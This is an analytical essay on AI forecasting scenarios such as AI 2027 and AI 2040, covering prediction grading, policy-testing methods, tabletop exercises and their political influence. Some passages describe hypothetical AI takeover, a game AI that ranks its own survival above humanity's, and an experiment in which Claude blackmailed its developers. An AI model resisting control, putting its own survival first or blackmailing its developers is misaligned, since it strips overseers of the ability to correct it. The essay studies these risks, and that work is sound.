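*What 2026 Looks Like* is the oldest of these scenarios and the only one that covers a period now almost over. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that a reader who didn't notice its publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the previous four years. He was launching *AI 2027*, which he had helped write, so his assessment was partly an advertisement.

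In his 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo gave a more mixed review of his own predictions, judging some only partly right and others too vague to assess. His date for Diplomacy was three years too late. He had also expected AI to make propaganda far more powerful, but an AI 2027 author has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

The essay got the general direction right, which is impressive for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. But there is no agreed way to score its predictions, and until the Kulveit bet is settled, the best-known assessments of them come from the essay's author and a collaborator.

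### Sixty-five per cent of the pace

AI 2027 contains many more numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked it against the year that had just ended. For each numerical prediction they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. They then averaged these by category and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They also judged that most of the story's descriptions were on track. Some of the results varied widely:

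| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points when the authors expected 13.

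The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises the score to 75%, and taking their median raises it to 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly rejected those higher figures because they care more about what AI can do than about how much hardware it uses. The result for time horizons is less reassuring. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their 2025 model but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research at the start of 2025, so the story's starting estimate was too high.

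Descriptive predictions are harder to grade. AI agents struggled to gain widespread use in 2025, as AI 2027 predicted. But its long passage on how companies train their models was already true when it was published, and the authors admitted that this was an easy prediction. They also predicted no more incidents as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a possible counterexample, since users had provoked some of the behaviour but not all of it. An independent grader might have marked it as a miss. The authors published a spreadsheet of their numerical gradings, so others can redo the calculations.

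In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 24 months after publication. If real progress stays at 65% of the story's pace, those 24 months would take about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65), putting the superhuman coder in roughly May 2028. At 75%, they would take 32 months (24 ÷ 0.75), putting it in roughly December 2027.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 there, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the pace is unlikely to stay constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI that speeds up AI research would make the dates earlier.

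### Back to 2027

By July, the authors had added a note to the February post saying that the pace looked more like 75%. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. From that figure they projected that an "Automated Coder" would arrive in mid-2027. This is an AI so useful for writing code that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

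They had also changed the method by dropping expired predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was the badly missed forecast for a coding test. Dropping old targets is reasonable, but some of the improvement since February may come from this change rather than from faster progress.

Measuring progress as a pace also assumes that reality is following the story's path at a different speed. In AI 2027, China has merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues found no sign of this, and a percentage can't show whether it is late or will never happen. They thought AI companies' security was behind the story too. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public concern about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspected a better measure would have. They correctly predicted China's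 lag, at about six months against a measured seven.

The team's forecasts had meanwhile moved away from 2027 and back. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when AI 2027 came out and later slipped to about 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, that median was November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after October 2070. The differences between the authors' forecasts were larger than any change that grading had led them to make.

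Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident in August because extrapolations from time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up in coding all gave him similar dates. But he had picked the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They could not settle on an explanation for the error.

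The effect of AI on AI research was now five months ahead of AI 2027, though in February and August it had been one of the measures furthest behind. Such a fast reversal suggests the earlier gradings had put a precise number on something nobody could yet measure well. The authors shortened their forecasts sharply. Most of their simple extrapolations had the superhuman AI researcher arriving between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

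The researcher Karthik Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that people were updating too quickly. METR's evidence is about automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at everything, because the latter kind of AI may need data from other fields that research alone can't supply. METR didn't study that step, so its report gives them little reason to change their minds. The report supports the forecast about AI researchers much more strongly, although its evidence comes from a single company.

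## How are the scenarios meant to change policy, and is there evidence that they do?

The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The writer supposes that a government has adopted a policy and tries to write a plausible story in which it succeeds. The writer then checks whether the world of the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every company and country has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If two countries sign a treaty and neither looks for a way to cheat, the writer has to explain why or revise the story, and perhaps the policy.

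### Liability and verification

One of the project's examples is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether the AI shares its goals. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would cripple OpenBrain's research and give DeepCent the lead. A liability law might have stopped some risky public releases earlier in the story, but it does little to change this choice, because no court would be left to award damages after an AI takeover.

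The authors accept that liability could work against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, because the courts would still exist to enforce it. They object when people who fear a race and AIs with the wrong goals recommend liability anyway. But their conclusion depends heavily on the lead being only two months. A company with a two-year lead would have time to stop, and the threat of lawsuits might help persuade it to.

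The other case comes from the drafting of AI 2040. Its writers wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Then they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify that both sides were complying, and much of that technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to build it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. This also changed which policies they wanted governments to pursue now. An arms-control specialist would probably have raised verification at the start, without needing a story. Still, before publishing, the writers found a serious gap in a plan they wanted to succeed.

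They don't think passing the test makes a policy good. They compare it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should insist on seeing but isn't a reason to hire the builder. They also think the method suits "grand plans" better than small measures. To test a small measure, they suggest adding it to the story the author already expects. If the ending stays the same, the author can look for a story in which the measure matters and ask how much the expected events had to change to produce it.

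One reader objected that the equilibrium test fails for leaders like Donald Trump because they don't reliably follow their country's interests. The test does allow people to act against their own interests, as long as the story gives an explicit reason. This exception is sensible, but it makes the test easier to pass, since a writer can explain away an awkward incentive by making a leader ignorant or impulsive.

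### Plan A

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project presents a policy plan as a full-length story. The US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave four principles behind the plan: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. He included reversibility because the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, a new race would start with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster. The plan therefore includes destroying the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

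Verification is now one of the more detailed parts of the plan. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A, the plan they recommend, at only 5–20%. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo thinks there would still be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. AI 2027 can be checked against events, but the authors' estimate implies an 80–95% chance that nothing like Plan A will be tried, so the main way to test its predicted effects is to criticize the plot.

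The AI Futures Project wrote that scenario scrutiny is rare because people don't want to find problems in their own favourite policies. It asked critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans instead of "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". The story compares Plan A with four alternatives, ranging from an all-out race to a shutdown.

The broadest critique came from a consultant who had worked part-time for the project for a year. The project paid for the critique and asked the consultant to post it at the launch, but didn't review it. The consultant called AI 2040 an optimistic forecast, which is neither a prediction nor a set of recommendations, and argued that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, alignment becomes a science in 2038 in the story, and humanity hands control to AIs in 2040. A handover that year could be the authors'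 ideal or the slowest one they think politicians would accept. The consultant wanted a far slower handover and had advised the team to remove every date after the deal. Many people will hear only the title and may conclude that the authors recommend giving AIs power by 2040.

This criticism seems right. It is clear whether the signing of the deal is a recommendation or a prediction, but governments in the story keep making choices for another decade, and any of those choices could be either.

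The consultant also thought the authors had accepted a sudden takeoff too uncritically, since AI's effects on the world had lagged far behind its test scores. Kokotajlo sympathized with the critique in general but rejected this part. He pointed out that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, and that speeding up AI research inside a company is a real effect, probably the most important one. METR's later estimate that AI had substantially accelerated Anthropic's progress supports him on that last point, but it doesn't show how quickly the rest of the economy would change.

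Other critics doubted that the plan was politically realistic. The news site Semafor said it read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside self-interest. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post asked why the US government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, given that voters dislike them and AI dominates the election in the story. The reader applied the equilibrium test well by identifying a powerful actor with an incentive that the plot leaves out.

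Another reader asked why governments capable of such a deal wouldn't dismantle the chip industry. A member of the team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that if chips were scarce, a secret project with 100,000 of them might gain a decisive advantage that it wouldn't have under Plan A. The plan is detailed enough to make exchanges like this possible, whether or not any government follows it.

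Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn the ideas into something compelling. If so, the project's plan for influencing policy depends on people outside the project.

### Five futures with no odds

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows the older practice of scenario planning, in which planners write several contrasting futures and check decisions against all of them. It starts from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and who can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

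The office developed the method for an earlier edition in 2023. It took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. After removing the incoherent ones it had 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition made job displacement a separate uncertainty and again has five futures:

| Future | AI progress by 2030 | Effect on jobs |
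|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Losses in certain sectors |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Labour markets adapt, with many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread losses |
| Take-Off | Accelerates rapidly | Widespread losses |

Take-Off resembles the world of AI 2027, with misaligned AI and a race in which safety comes second. The office gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies in each future.

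A scheme to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI shows how the methods differ. It might do well in Augmented Growth but would probably fail in Take-Off. A department would learn that the scheme's success depends on which future arrives, but not whether the scheme is worth the risk. The AI Futures Project also uses retraining as an example, asking which jobs the workers would move to and how long AI researchers would take to automate those as well. This gives a reason why the scheme would fail, but only in a future where AI can do nearly everything.

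Scenario planning is therefore better than scenario scrutiny at finding policies that would work in only one future, so it is probably more useful for a training budget. It is weaker at showing how rivals would respond to a policy year after year. Scenario scrutiny mainly tests those responses, and a treaty with China needs that test.

The office says departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies. That is more official use than AI 2027 is known to have had, but the office doesn't name a policy that changed as a result.

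### The tabletop exercise

In the AI Futures Project's four-hour tabletop exercise, 8–14 players act as the US president, China, the head of an AI company, the AI itself and other roles. The players supply the reactions that an author would otherwise have to imagine. Because each player pursues the goals of one role, the team thinks the resulting stories come close to equilibrium.

The game starts at the point in the AI 2027 story, April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that moment as the last one that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war.

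In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. He acknowledges the limitation that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could.

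Another player tried two variants. In one, a worried and competent US government led an international pause, much as in Plan A, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent power, and the AIs won easily, because China had nothing to offer an American government and company that were ahead and didn't care about the danger. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and the player wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game. One session of each variant is weak evidence about diplomacy, but the sessions gave the player a specific hypothesis, that a pause may depend on which country proposes it. A third player was less impressed. They had learned about as much from a different exercise that took 90 minutes, and they wished the results of both games depended less on the facilitator's quick decisions.

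The team's counts of its exercises differ because they come from different dates. The 25 or so behind AI 2027 took place before April 2025. The AI Futures Project's funding proposal from that year gives about 30 in its plans for the spring and about 35 in its summary. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, lists more than 200 participants, which is consistent with the 240 to 420 places that 30 exercises would have.

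Past players include congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team planned several games for senior officials in Washington in May 2025 and hoped to reach hundreds of people there that year. As evidence of the exercise's effects, the team reported that two people had changed career paths because of it.

The think tank RAND publishes findings from similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games about an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15–20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Outsiders would learn much more from a similar report on the AI Futures Project's games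 than they can from a handful of players' accounts.

### Readers, converts and laws

Many people have seen the scenarios. The 2025 funding proposal reported about a million unique visitors to the AI 2027 website, coverage in the New York Times and 5,000 subscribers to the project's blog. Vice President JD Vance has said that he read AI 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #117*, a newsletter from May 2025, called Vance's thoughts on AI "remarkably good". Vance was willing to discuss a pause but worried that China might not join one. Two readers disagreed about whether this showed that AI 2027 had succeeded, though neither could know what Vance would have said without reading it. One took his comments as proof that it had failed, since he still thought about a pause in terms of a race with China. The other thought it an immense success for any piece of writing that a vice president had not dismissed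 the idea.

There is less evidence that the scenarios changed people's minds, and much of it comes from supporters. Austin Chen, who approved the funding proposal on the donation site Manifund, wrote that AI 2027 had "certainly shaped" how he thought about the next few years. He was also donating to the project, as was Neel Nanda.

The clearest sign of official attention comes from the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament. In January 2026, Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town asked how the government was preparing for rapid advances in AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His follow-up question mentioned "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister, Lord Leong, replied by describing the existing work of the government's AI Security Institute. When another peer asked for a timetable for laws on AGI and superintelligence,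 Lord Leong didn't give one.

A week later, the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened by thanking ControlAI, a campaign group, for its support. He quoted the AI Security Institute and the head of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by July more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing a campaign, run through ControlAI, for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. This lobbying explains Parliament's interest at least as well as AI 2027 does.

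Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported on a US House hearing in June 2025, less than three months after AI 2027 appeared. One member was preparing an AGI Safety Act, and another asked about automated AI research, the central event of the scenario. But the article didn't credit AI 2027 for the members' interest, and a third member cited an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had blackmailed its developers.

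Later events also have explanations other than the scenarios. At a House roundtable in April 2026, one congressman asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, links members' fears to Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a 2026 House bill, would have a federal standards agency track AI's role in building better AI. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the bill as a direct response to a different document, *Pacing the Frontier*.

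Some of the people behind these efforts may well have read AI 2027. But the timing alone is poor evidence that it influenced them, because AI was improving fast enough to alarm lawmakers even without the scenario.

### Do the stories feed the race?

Marcus thinks AI 2027 probably had a bad effect. He argued that the scenario works as marketing for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by convincing investors that AGI is near. He also thought that a plot about conflict between the US and China would increase the fears of hawks in both countries, who would then give the companies more money and power. He complained that the story left out the option of working with China, and he proposed a joint safety effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. His comments were mainly about the darker ending.

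AI 2040 largely answers the complaint about China, since its whole plan depends on a deal between the American and Chinese governments. One defender of AI 2027 also pointed out that American officials had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade. The scenario therefore probably didn't cause the rivalry, though it could have made it worse. Marcus didn't name any investor or official whom the story had pushed towards a faster race, so his claim has the same weakness as claims that AI 2027 improved policy.

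The consultant's version of the argument also applies to AI 2040. A plan that assumes the US and China will race unless a fully verifiable treaty stops them makes racing look normal and trust look naive. If leaders believe the prediction, they may make it come true. The consultant compared this reasoning to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, although the two superpowers avoided a nuclear war. The consultant expected AI to cause so much disruption at home that both governments would become cautious, and thought a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation.

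Kokotajlo has since moved in that direction. In the July 2026 interview, he said the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, an approach that AI 2040 mentions only in an aside. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too.
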